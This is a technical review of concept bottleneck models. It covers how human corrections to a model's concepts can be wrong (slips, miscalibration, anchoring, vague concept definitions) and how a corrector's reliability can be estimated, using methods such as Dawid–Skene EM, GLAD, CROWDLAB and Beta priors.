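# Accounting for human error when people correct a model's internal concepts

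## Concept corrections and the assumption that the person is right

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates properties of the input, called concepts, that a person could check by looking. For a knee x-ray, these might include whether there is a bone spur and whether the space in the joint has narrowed. The model then computes its answer, such as the severity of the arthritis, from those estimates alone. A person who disagrees with an estimate can therefore change it, and the model will compute a new answer from the changed list. Researchers call this change an intervention. "Correction" is a plainer word, though a correction can be wrong.

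Concept corrections are appealing because a radiologist cannot usefully inspect the millions of weights inside a neural network, but she can point out a bone spur that the network missed. The usual procedure then replaces the model's value with hers and treats hers as certain. People do misread x-rays, but most of the research assumes that the person is right. Almost all of that research concerns image classifiers trained on pictures with concept labels.

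### From image to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the method its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reviving an idea from earlier work on recognising faces and animals. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor $g$ takes an input $x$ and estimates the probability $p_i$ that each concept $i$ is present. The label predictor $f$ takes those probabilities and returns the prediction $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. We write $v_i$ for the value that a person, the corrector, gives for concept $i$.

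Take a toy model with two concepts, bone spur and narrowed joint, and invented weights. Suppose the label predictor computes the probability of severe arthritis as

$$\sigma(-4 + 3p_{\text{spur}} + 3p_{\text{narrow}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a certain x-ray the concept predictor returns 0.2 for the spur and 0.9 for the narrowing. The sum is −0.7 and the probability of severe arthritis comes out at 0.33. A radiologist looks at the same x-ray, sees a spur, and sets $v_{\text{spur}} = 1$. The sum is now 1.7 and the probability 0.85. The concept predictor played no part in the second calculation, and neither did the pixels. If what she saw was a flaw in the image and the knee has no spur, the result is still 0.85.

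Replacing $p_i$ with a $v_i$ of exactly 0 or 1 is a hard override. How well $f$ performs after one depends partly on how it was trained, and Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. An independent model trains $f$ on the true concept labels. A sequential model trains $g$ first, then trains $f$ on the outputs of $g$, including its mistakes. A joint model trains both together, with a weight that sets the trade-off between concept accuracy and label accuracy. Only the independent scheme trains $f$ on the clean values that a correction supplies.

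In many classifiers, $f$ receives raw scores (logits) instead of probabilities, and no finite logit corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues therefore set the score to the 5th percentile of its values in the training data for "absent" and the 95th for "present", a choice they admit is ad hoc.

### Concepts as vectors

One number per concept is a tight squeeze. If the list of concepts leaves out something the label depends on, $f$ cannot recover it. The concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced to ease this, gives each concept a vector. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the image, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent". A small scoring function reads both and produces $p_i$, and the label predictor receives the mixture

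$$p_i c_i^+ + (1 - p_i) c_i^-.$$

A correction changes the mixing weight. If the model had $p_i = 0.1$ and the corrector says the concept is present, the mixture $0.1c_i^+ + 0.9c_i^-$ becomes $c_i^+$. Both vectors come from the image, so the corrected slot still carries information about the image beyond whether the concept is present. In a plain CBM, the corrected slot holds only the corrector's number.

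A follow-up by Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, covers both kinds of model with one formula. The mixing weight for concept $i$ is

$$w_i = \mu_i v_i + (1 - \mu_i) p_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is 1 if someone corrects the concept and 0 if not. For a plain CBM, the "vectors" are simply the numbers 1 and 0. The formula puts the assumption about people in plain view, because $\mu_i$ is a switch. When it is on, the model's own estimate drops out altogether, however good it was. Letting the corrector state a probability, say $v_i = 0.7$, softens the new value (this is soft replacement) but $p_i$ still vanishes.

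Training can reinforce the same assumption. The 2022 embedding models are trained with a procedure called RandInt, which randomly replaces each $p_i$ with the true concept label, a quarter of the time in the main experiments. The 2023 model learns a rule for choosing which concepts to ask about, and its training penalises predicting the wrong label more heavily after a run of corrections than before it. Both methods make the model more responsive to corrections, but the corrections used in training come from the dataset's labels, so this training does not teach $f$ to discount a corrected value.

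### What the first experiments showed

Koh and colleagues tested corrections on two tasks. The first used 36,369 observations of knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients with or at risk of the disease. The model graded severity from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. Correcting two of them cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were corrected, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. In one joint model, trained with very little weight on the concepts, even correct values slightly raised the error.

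The second task was to name the species of a bird from a photograph. Before any correction, the models misidentified 20% to 24% of the test birds. Corrections again helped substantially, but a large gain took several of them, perhaps because the experiment picked them in random order. Here each correction covered a group of related concepts, on the reasoning that a person asked about a wing would name its colour rather than answer yes or no to each colour.

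In both experiments, the corrections came from an "oracle", meaning the dataset's own labels, rather than from radiologists or birdwatchers. Koh and colleagues called the bird results "still optimistic", partly because those results "assume that human experts do not make mistakes in identifying concepts". They also took the x-ray results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might beat either one alone, but said that showing this would need careful studies with people.

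The x-ray oracle relied on human judgment. Two radiologists read each knee for the overall grade, and a third helped settle certain disagreements. Two also read joint space narrowing, but a single reader judged all the other concepts, so the "true" values for those are one person's opinion. The study did not assess those concepts in patients who never reached the usual threshold for osteoarthritis, and the researchers who prepared the data filled in zeros. This is reasonable, but it means that the experiment measured agreement with recorded values, not necessarily with what the x-rays showed.

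### The standard curve

Most later papers kept the same procedure. Researchers run the model on a set of test images, choose a concept, replace the model's value with the dataset's label, recompute the prediction, and measure accuracy over the whole set. They then correct another concept as well and repeat the measurement. They plot accuracy (or error) against the number of concepts corrected, and take a steeper curve to mean a better model or a better way of choosing concepts.

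Choosing which concepts to correct matters because expert time is expensive. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for making this choice. The table lists the main ones, with Skyline added from other work.

| Rule | Concept corrected first | Usable without the true answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | Yes |
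| Uncertainty | The one whose $p_i$ is nearest 0.5 | Yes |
| Contribution | The one with the largest influence on the output, measured by gradients | Yes |
| Expected change | The one whose correction should move the prediction most | Yes |
| Expected drop in uncertainty | The one whose correction should make the prediction most decided | Yes |
| Concept loss | The one the model has most wrong | No |
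| Skyline | The one whose true value most raises the probability of the true label | No |

On the bird data, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when the model's most uncertain concepts were corrected first. On SkinCon, a set of skin images, expected change beat the other usable rules by a smaller margin. It also needs more computation, with $2k + 2$ runs of the label predictor for $k$ concepts, or 226 for the usual version of the bird data. Skyline is an approximate upper bound on what any rule could achieve.

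None of these scores has a term for the corrector. Expected change comes closest, since it considers both possible answers:

$$s_i = (1 - p_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + p_i\, D(\hat{y}_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y}),$$

where $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=1}$ are the predictions after setting concept $i$ to 0 or 1, and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far each departs from the current one. But the weights are the model's own probabilities that the concept is absent or present. They would equal the chances of hearing "no" or "yes" only from a person whose answer always matched the truth. The uncertainty rule has a different weakness. It sends people the concepts the model finds hardest, and if the bird's tail is behind a branch, people will find it hard too. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, raise this worry, and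 describe the usual assumption as one in which people are "oracles who are always certain and correct".

The curve can also be computed for a corrector who makes mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of corrections as accuracy afterwards minus accuracy before, under a limit on how many concepts the corrector may change. That definition doesn't specify where the new values come from. Researchers took them from the labels for convenience and have kept doing so.

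### The bird dataset

Much of the evidence below comes from one collection of photographs, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB, while the next most common dataset appeared in 22. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, describe 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups such as wing colour and beak shape. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, provided the labels. Wah and colleagues warned at the time that attribute labels are more open to error and subjectivity than species labels.

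According to Koh and colleagues, a single worker who was not a birding expert made each annotation, and some workers saw a red belly where others saw a rufous one. To correct for this, they took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They then dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left the 112 concepts that most papers now use.

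The vote makes the labels more consistent but sometimes false. Shin and colleagues give the black tern as an example. Most photographs of the species show black underparts and a minority show white, but after the vote all of them count as black. The evaluation would therefore count it as a mistake if a careful person answered "white" for one of the pale birds.

Hidden parts cause a similar problem. Researchers commonly set a concept to 0 when the relevant part of the bird is out of sight, which records "cannot tell" as "no". To isolate the effect, Shin and colleagues used only images on which the model already had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose with each correction, to more than seven times its starting level. So even the oracle behind the standard curve, which is assumed to be always right, supplies some wrong values.

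The vote discards the time and certainty recorded with the original labels. In the GitHub copy of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, each label comes with the number of seconds the worker spent and a code for how sure the worker was. Later experiments use the certainty ratings "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) shows that these ratings vary sensibly with the picture. A poor photograph of a whip-poor-will received many "guessing" ratings, and workers who saw an ivory gull were certain about its crown but very unsure about its legs.

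Turning a mark into a number is harder. Collins and colleagues point out that a worker gave one mark for a whole group of attributes. A worker who chose "probably" for a beak may have been certain that it was not rounded and undecided only between dagger-shaped and pointed, or may have been unsure about every attribute in the group. "Probably" also has no agreed value, and when Collins and colleagues tried different probabilities for it, the accuracy of the corrected model changed, at times dramatically.

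### A correction as evidence

Research on the same birds treated people as fallible well before CBMs took their current form. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) presented a system that identified a bird by asking the user questions and allowed for "imperfect user responses". The 2014 version by Branson and colleagues estimates how often people give each answer for each species. As a hypothetical example, if workers say "white belly" for 60% of the pictures of one species and 5% of another, that answer favours the first species by twelve to one. The calculation uses the answer as a clue to the species without assuming that the belly is white.

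A CBM represents the value of a concept but not what someone said about it, so the idea does not carry over directly. In the toy example, the model put the chance of a bone spur at 0.2 and the radiologist reported one. Overriding the model changes the estimate to 1, while ignoring her leaves it at 0.2. If she is better than chance but sometimes wrong, the best estimate is between these values. It depends on how often she reports spurs that are not there, how often she misses real ones, and how reliable the model's 0.2 is. The standard procedure uses none of this information.

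## How people err when they correct concepts

If a radiologist reports a bone spur that isn't there, she may have clicked the wrong box, misread a blurry image, or accepted a spur the model had already marked. The model receives the same wrong value in all three cases, but the remedy and the chance that she will repeat the mistake depend on the cause.

Random errors lean in no particular direction, so they tend to cancel out over many answers, while systematic errors keep leaning the same way. Either kind may also be predictable, meaning that the picture, the concept or the person's past answers show when to expect it.

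| Kind of error | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A radiologist means "present" and clicks "absent" | Mostly random, hard to predict |
| Real uncertainty | The bird's tail is behind a branch, so a birdwatcher guesses its shape | Often random in direction, predictable from the picture |
| Misstated confidence | Someone says "100%" for answers that turn out right 80% of the time | Systematic, predictable from past answers |
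| Weakness on one concept | Someone names most colours well but never uses the word "buff" | Systematic, predictable from past answers on that concept |
| Disagreement about meaning | Two people read an email and only one calls its tone "operational" | Systematic for each person, predictable where the definition is vague |
| Anchoring | A pathologist who would have said 40% sees the model's 60% and says 50% | Systematic, always towards the model's value |

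Asking a second person catches most slips. It doesn't help when a tail is hidden, because the second person can't see it either, and it may not help with "buff" if hardly anyone uses the word. When two people disagree about what a concept means, both may have read the email correctly, and an answer is wrong only if it doesn't fit the definition used to label the model's training data.

### Simulated doubt

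The most detailed study of uncertain corrections is by Collins and colleagues, who began with artificial correctors because they could set the amount of doubt exactly. They built a dataset called UMNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each example is a row of ten digits, all zeros and ones. There is one concept per digit (whether it is a one), and the label is the number of ones in the row. For digit $i$, the corrector's value is a random draw

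$$v_i \sim \begin{cases} U(0, \delta) & \text{if the digit is 0} \\ U(1-\delta, 1) & \text{if the digit is 1,} \end{cases}$$

where $U$ means that every value in the range is equally likely and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of doubt. They also blended each digit with one of the opposite kind in the same proportion. A value of 0.3 therefore goes with a picture that is 30% one and 70% zero.

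This corrector is more reliable than any person. Its value always matches the picture and falls on the wrong side of one half only when $\delta$ exceeds 0.5; at $\delta = 0.6$, this happens one time in six. Even so, a little doubt made corrections much less useful to models trained on labels that expressed no doubt, and at $\delta = 0.6$ the accuracy of the concept embedding models fell sharply. Some of that loss probably comes from the blended pictures, which also make the uncorrected digits harder to read.

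Models trained on uncertain labels, with $\delta$ at 0.2 or 0.4, performed better under corrections at 0.4 and 0.6 than models trained on labels without uncertainty, but training with too much uncertainty was harmful.

Collins and colleagues then added the same artificial doubt to the labels of CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, where the model used 13 concepts to predict whether an x-ray was free of findings. Corrections again became less useful. CheXpert also has real "uncertain" marks on about 5% of its concept labels, although these may reflect how the labels were extracted rather than a radiologist's doubt. Entering these marks as 0 treated "not sure" the same as "no", and any value above 0 gave better predictions. Training on the marks made little difference, partly because there were so few.

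### Turning "probably" into a number

People rarely express doubt as a probability. Researchers who use the certainty marks in CUB must choose a number for each mark and decide which attributes in the group it applies to.

Suppose a worker chooses "dagger" from five possible beak shapes and marks her answer "probably", which means 0.7. If her doubt applies to every shape, "dagger" gets 0.7 and each of the other four gets 0.3. These values add up to 1.9, but they should add up to 1 because a beak has only one shape. If her doubt is only between "dagger" and "pointed", "dagger" gets 0.7, "pointed" gets 0.3 and the others stay at 0. Collins and colleagues found that the broad reading could make corrections substantially less useful, probably because it treats workers as less sure than they were.

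Here too, training on labels that expressed uncertainty helped. Moderate uncertainty worked best, with labels averaged across everyone who had labelled a bird of that species. Models trained this way performed better even on the hardest case, the broad reading of a single worker's marks.

### What 89 people said about birds

Collins and colleagues asked people for probabilities directly, to avoid guessing what "probably" meant. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and gave each person two photographs from CUB. For each of the 28 concept groups, participants ticked the attributes they found plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, holds 4,984 answers. Several trained models had all misidentified the birds in about half of the photographs, so the birds were harder to identify than usual.

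These answers make it possible to measure calibration, the agreement between the probabilities people state and how often they are right. Collins and colleagues used the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of cases in which the attribute was present, and averages the gaps:

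$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share present}_b - \text{stated probability}_b\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$.

By this measure, most participants were reasonably well calibrated and a few were very poorly calibrated. But the measure understates miscalibration because so many attributes are obviously absent. Someone who correctly answered "0%" for 90 attributes like purple wings, then answered "100%" for ten others and was right about six, would have an error of only 0.04, even though 40% of her "100%" answers were wrong.

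Participants systematically underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by ticking only a few of the plausible attributes, which left the others at 0, and by rounding a likely one up to 100. Answers also clustered at 50, where the bar started, so some of the apparent doubt probably came from the interface. Because these errors are regular, they could in principle be corrected for.

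Accuracy also varied by concept. People had little trouble with eye colour, but their answers on size and upperparts colour were much more spread out. Participants rarely chose "buff", even for birds that were buff. People who saw the same photograph often disagreed, especially about wing shape and pattern.

The reference answer in these comparisons was the average of the original CUB labels for the species. Much like the majority vote, this penalises correct answers about unusual birds. Collins and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but say they also found genuine mistakes when they checked answers by hand.

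Using the CUB-S answers as corrections was a harder test than using artificial doubt. Models trained on the older "probably" marks recovered some, but not all, of the accuracy that other models lost. Even with Skyline, a rule that uses the right answer to pick each concept, the early corrections helped but the last ones, which often included upperparts colour, did harm. This is probably a natural limit of training on labels averaged over many workers, which can prepare a model for doubt in general but contain no information about a particular person who says 100% when she should say 80%.

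### People correcting a working model

The CUB-S participants answered every question and never saw a model's estimates. Someone correcting a model in use sees its answer first, chooses what to change, and usually works alone. Very few studies cover people in that position.

Most papers simulate the person who corrects the concepts. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a typical example, replaces every predicted concept with the dataset's label and describes this as simulating a clinician. In *Selective Concept Models* (2023), people only chose which concepts the model should use, and an oracle then made the corrections. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) calls for tests in realistic settings, where the interface and human psychology may affect the result.

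In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first studies of people using concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on a shared task. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, with a slider for every concept. In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total of the player's hand. Half of them had sliders.

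Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) later ran two larger experiments, described in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They had 363 people sort emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and 342 people tell two species of sparrow apart. Each participant saw ten items, of which the model got eight right. In each experiment, one group could switch any of six concepts on or off by clicking on it, which is a hard override.

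Across both papers, 237 people could change a concept, and 142 of them did. Only 12 of the 237 were experts in the task.

### Choosing what to correct

Many people don't correct concepts even when they can. Only seven of the 12 dermatologists in the study by Furby and colleagues changed anything, and two people made almost 60 of the 93 changes. Of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders, 23 used them. About a third of the people who could click on concepts in the experiments by Bogani and colleagues never did.

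Those who did make changes had some sense of where the model was wrong:

| Experiment | Wrong concept values changed | Right concept values changed | Average changes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% | 6.87 |
| Sparrows | 33% | 5% | 9.62 |

The most common error was leaving a wrong value unchanged. People did this with 78% of the wrong values for emails and 67% for sparrows. Even excluding those who never clicked, people changed only about a third of the wrong values for emails and half for sparrows.

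Most concept values are already correct, so people can make many unnecessary changes even if they change only a small share of the correct values. Each participant saw 60 values. If nobody changed the same value twice, the figures in the table imply that nearly two thirds of the changes to emails and about a fifth of the changes to sparrows replaced a value that already matched the reference label.

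Not all of these were mistakes, because the instructions invited participants to click on concepts to see whether the prediction would change. A changed value may therefore not reflect what the person believed. Furby and colleagues tried to separate corrections from experiments by counting a change as an error correction only if the person moved a slider once and left it close to one end. By that rule the dermatologists made 48 error corrections and 45 exploratory adjustments, and the blackjack players made 83 and 160. The rule is rough, since one of the blackjack models got 99.8% of concepts right in testing, yet 11 of the 84 changes its users made count as error corrections. Software that records every changed value as the person's opinion will include some experiments.

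Whether people correct a concept may also depend on the model's final answer. When the dermatologists changed a concept, they agreed with the model's initial diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 82% in other cases. Perhaps experimenting with the concepts changed their minds. But if they went to the concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis, their corrections partly reflect that disagreement rather than an independent assessment of the skin. The first group has about 32 cases, too few to tell which explanation is right.

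Self-selection also makes it hard to judge whether correcting helps. In the sparrow experiment, people who could change concepts identified 83% of the birds correctly. Excluding those who never clicked raised the figure to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the model's prediction. Bogani and colleagues accept that the people who clicked may have been more motivated. They doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable one with emails. Their own tables weaken this argument a little, because with emails the exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to people with no help, from 1.65 to 2.04.

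Simulations usually assume that the person correcting a model already knows which concepts it got wrong. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), on cancer imaging, simulates a clinician by replacing exactly those concepts, and lists this assumption among its limitations.

### Disagreement about meaning

Whether a correction counts as wrong depends on the definition of the concept. Two researchers on Bogani and colleagues' team separately labelled the experiments' emails and birds, using the definitions given to participants. They agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels, which covered concepts such as "operational tone" and "problem alert". If two people who designed the study differ on about a quarter of the email labels, participants will too.

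Large language models produced the original email labels, using examples from experts. A participant whose choice to switch off "operational tone" was counted as wrong may therefore have interpreted the phrase differently than a language model did.

In the sparrow experiment, the researchers renamed several concepts to make them easier to understand. The CUB attribute "brown crown" became "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. An attribute for the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, became one for the eyebrow. A participant who saw no tuft and switched off "crested head" would have been right about the bird. But the model had learned that value from labels for brown crowns, so she would have entered "the crown is not brown" with no way of knowing it.

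Slips are easier to understand, and researchers make them too. Bogani and colleagues found that two emails had the wrong concept values because of human error, and they discarded the 91 answers about one of them.

### Seeing the model's answer first

People who correct a concept usually see an existing value first, and anchoring is the tendency to stay close to such a value. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown. They worked under time pressure for half of the images.

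A common measure of such influence is the weight of advice,

$$\omega = \frac{F - I}{A - I},$$

where $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. A pathologist who first said 40%, saw 60% and settled on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The influence grew under time pressure, and more experienced experts relied on the system less.

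Moving towards advice is often sensible, and the experts did better overall with the AI than without it. However, in about 7% of cases, they gave up a correct first judgment for a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

Showing people the concepts behind a prediction may not protect them from the model's errors. *Proto-Caps*, a paper on a model for lung scans, describes a test in which six radiologists saw the model's diagnosis either alone or with scores for attributes of the nodule. The explanations made them more accurate when the model was right and more likely to be wrong when it was wrong. But when the model of Bogani and colleagues was wrong about an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only its prediction. Seeing that the model had misread the email may have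 made them more cautious.

None of these results directly measures anchoring on a concept in a CBM, because neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues asked participants to judge the concepts before seeing the model's values. Anchoring matters for anyone who wants to combine a person's judgment with the model's. Suppose the pathologist's 50% is already an even mix of her own 40% and the model's 60%. If software then averages her answer with the model's as if the two were independent, the model gets three quarters of the weight.

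### Answering alone

Dataset labels often combine several people's answers, but a person using a model supplies only their own. The usual CUB labels, for instance, are decided by majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes. When Collins and colleagues used such pooled labels as corrections, accuracy was markedly higher than when they used individual workers' answers.

If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A hard override treats a single corrector, who is right only 80% of the time, as always right. Voting would help much less with a shared habit, such as avoiding "buff", or with anchoring, because three people who see the same wrong value on the screen do not err independently.

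## Estimating how reliable a corrector is

Measuring a radiologist's reliability directly requires knowing which knees have a bone spur, so that we can count how often she reports one when it is there and how often she reports none when it isn't. Nobody has this information for the x-rays a model reads in use, or there would be no need for corrections.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of each observer contributing to medical records when the true answers are unknown. The model later became a standard tool for crowdsourcing, where many workers label the same data. No published study appears to have applied it or its successors to the corrections people make to a working CBM, so this use is still a proposal. Live correction also breaks several of the model's assumptions.

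### Error rates without an answer key

The Dawid–Skene model starts from a true value that nobody observes. For a yes-or-no concept, a share $\pi$ of the items have the concept. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each answer for each true value. With only two possible answers, the table for annotator $m$ comes down to two numbers:

$$a_m = P(\text{says present} \mid \text{present}), \qquad b_m = P(\text{says absent} \mid \text{absent}).$$

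A cautious radiologist might have $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.98$, meaning that she misses three spurs in ten but almost never reports one that isn't there. The model also assumes that annotators err independently given the truth. For example, A is no more likely to miss a spur that B missed than one that B reported.

Suppose 40% of knees have a spur. Annotator A is right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%, whatever the true value. A says "present" and the other two say "absent". Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each true value by the probability of the three answers given that value:

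$$\text{present: } 0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.0432$$

$$\text{absent: } 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.0252$$

The probability of a spur is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0252), or about 0.63, although the majority said there was none. A's answer multiplies the odds of a spur by nine, while B's and C's answers together divide them by only three and a half.

This calculation needs the reliabilities, and estimating the reliabilities seems to need the true values. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm gets round the circle by alternating between the two:

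1. Give each item $n$ a starting probability $q_n$ that the concept is present, such as the share of annotators who said so.
2. Treat the $q_n$ as fractional counts and estimate every annotator's reliability from them (the maximization step).
3. Use those reliabilities in Bayes' rule, as above, to compute a new $q_n$ for every item (the expectation step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

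In step 2, the estimates are

$$a_m = \frac{\sum_n q_n\,[m \text{ says present}]}{\sum_n q_n}, \qquad b_m = \frac{\sum_n (1-q_n)\,[m \text{ says absent}]}{\sum_n (1-q_n)},$$

where the sums cover the items that $m$ answered and a bracket equals 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The new $\pi$ is the average of the $q_n$. The knee in the example would count as 0.63 of a spur that A found and 0.37 of a healthy knee on which A raised a false alarm. B and C would get the opposite credit. Over many items, annotators who tend to agree with other reliable annotators gain weight.

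EM, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", can settle on a solution that is merely better than its close neighbours, so the starting values matter. In practice it often works well. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), compares it with majority voting on three datasets labelled by Mechanical Turk workers. EM reduced the share of wrong labels from 21% to 12% on one, from 10% to 7% on another and from 35% to 30% on the third. The largest improvement was on the smallest dataset, where 39 people labelled 108 items.

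### Hard items, changing people and the model's vote

Dawid and Skene's model has no place for hard items, such as a bird with a hidden tail, since each annotator's error rates are the same for every item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty with a model known as GLAD. It sets the probability that annotator $m$ is right about item $n$ at

$$\sigma(s_m t_n),$$

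where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $s_m$ is the annotator's skill and $t_n$ is a positive number that grows as the item gets easier. Someone with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when $t_n$ is 1 but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. A negative skill describes someone who does worse than chance.

If a system mostly asks people about hard cases, a reliability estimate based on ordinary pictures will be too high. GLAD can't fix this for a single corrector because it infers an item's difficulty from several people's answers.

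People also change. They learn, get tired or move to a hospital with a different scanner. Zhu, Xu and Yan (2015), in *Online Crowdsourcing*, adapted the Dawid–Skene method to process one item at a time. After item $j$, each running count $c$ moves part of the way towards the value for the new item:

$$c \leftarrow c + \eta_j\,(c_{\text{new}} - c).$$

The step sizes $\eta_j$ must shrink for the estimates to converge. With $\eta_j = 1/j$, the five-hundredth item closes only one five-hundredth of the gap. This suits the case that Zhu and colleagues analyse, in which each person's error rates stay fixed, but the estimates adjust slowly if a reliable person becomes careless. With a constant step they would adjust faster but never stop fluctuating.

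A third extension counts the machine as a witness. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, compared several ways of combining a trained classifier with people's labels. One adds the classifier's predictions to the data as if they came from another annotator. Another uses its probability for each item in place of the common starting value $\pi$. Their own method, CROWDLAB, takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and the annotators' labels, with a weight for each annotator of

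$$w_m = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{agreement with other annotators}}{1 - \text{accuracy of always giving the commonest label}}.$$

The denominator is useful for concepts that are usually absent. If a concept is absent from 90% of pictures, someone who always clicks "absent" will agree with careful colleagues about 90% of the time but still get a weight of about zero.

The main test used 10,000 small photographs of everyday things, labelled by 511 people. The researchers chose these people from a larger pool, starting with the least accurate. CROWDLAB did best overall. Goh and colleagues also report that counting the classifier as an annotator improved Dawid–Skene, but their detailed results show that the weaker of two classifiers made it worse at finding wrong labels. Without the classifier, errors were 13 times as common among the 100 labels that Dawid–Skene rated least trustworthy as in a random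 sample, but with it they were less than 9 times as common.

One likely reason is that the classifier had learned from the majority vote of the same annotators. It would then repeat some of their mistakes, and Dawid–Skene would count the repeated mistakes as independent support for the wrong labels. The concept predictor in a CBM could have the same problem if its training labels came from people who make the same mistakes as the corrector.

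### Starting with a new corrector

A new corrector has no record, so we need a first guess about her reliability. We can express it as a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. For example, $\text{Beta}(8, 2)$ has a mean of 0.8 and carries about as much information as ten checked answers, eight of them right. It would be a reasonable start if earlier correctors were right about 80% of the time and varied moderately in reliability.

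Suppose an expert panel then audits ten of her corrections and finds six right. Updating only requires adding the counts:

$$\text{Beta}(8 + 6,\; 2 + 4) = \text{Beta}(14, 6), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{14}{20} = 0.70.$$

The prior pulls the estimate from the corrector's raw score of 60% towards what is usual for correctors, and it matters less as audits accumulate. The standard deviation is still 0.10, so her true reliability could easily be 0.6 or 0.8. Halving the standard deviation would take about 63 more audited corrections with the same success rate.

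A corrector who works with the 112 concepts of the usual bird dataset has 224 reliabilities, two per concept, and measuring each of them that precisely would take over 16,000 audited answers. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) avoids this by giving each labeller a single accuracy, estimated from a comparatively small set of expert-verified labels. A compromise would be to use a corrector's overall record as the prior for each concept, so that the estimate for "wing colour" starts at her average and moves away from it only when audited answers support the change.

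A single reliability figure, averaged over all concepts, can hide a corrector's errors on the concept that matters. Skirzyński and colleagues compared an expert and a large language model as correctors on an artificial task of classifying robots. The classifier was right about 84.5% of the robots before any correction. When each corrector could change at most one concept per robot, the expert raised this to 88.6% and the language model lowered it to 83.9%. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers on one particular concept, the results swapped too.

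Researchers in causal discovery have used Beta priors for a single fallible expert. In *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023), Bazaluk, de Souza da Silva and colleagues have an expert look at two variables and choose one of four possible causal relations between them. They prove that repeated answers lead to the true relation if the expert is right more than a quarter of the time, the rate for random guessing. This holds even if their system starts with a wrong figure for the expert's reliability, as long as that figure is also above a quarter.

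The proof relies on independent answers to the same question, such as those of several experts. Two answers from one radiologist about the same knee are not independent, because she will mostly repeat her first answer.

Uncertainty about reliability also matters more for repeated answers than for single ones. Suppose a concept is initially equally likely to be present or absent. If a person with a $\text{Beta}(8, 2)$ record answers "present" once, the probability that it is present rises to 80%, the same as if her reliability were known to be exactly 0.8. If she gives five independent answers and four are "present", the probability is 98.5% with a known reliability of 0.8, but 94% with the Beta distribution. The second figure is lower because she may be less reliable than expected, which would weaken all five answers as evidence.

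### What the answers alone cannot reveal

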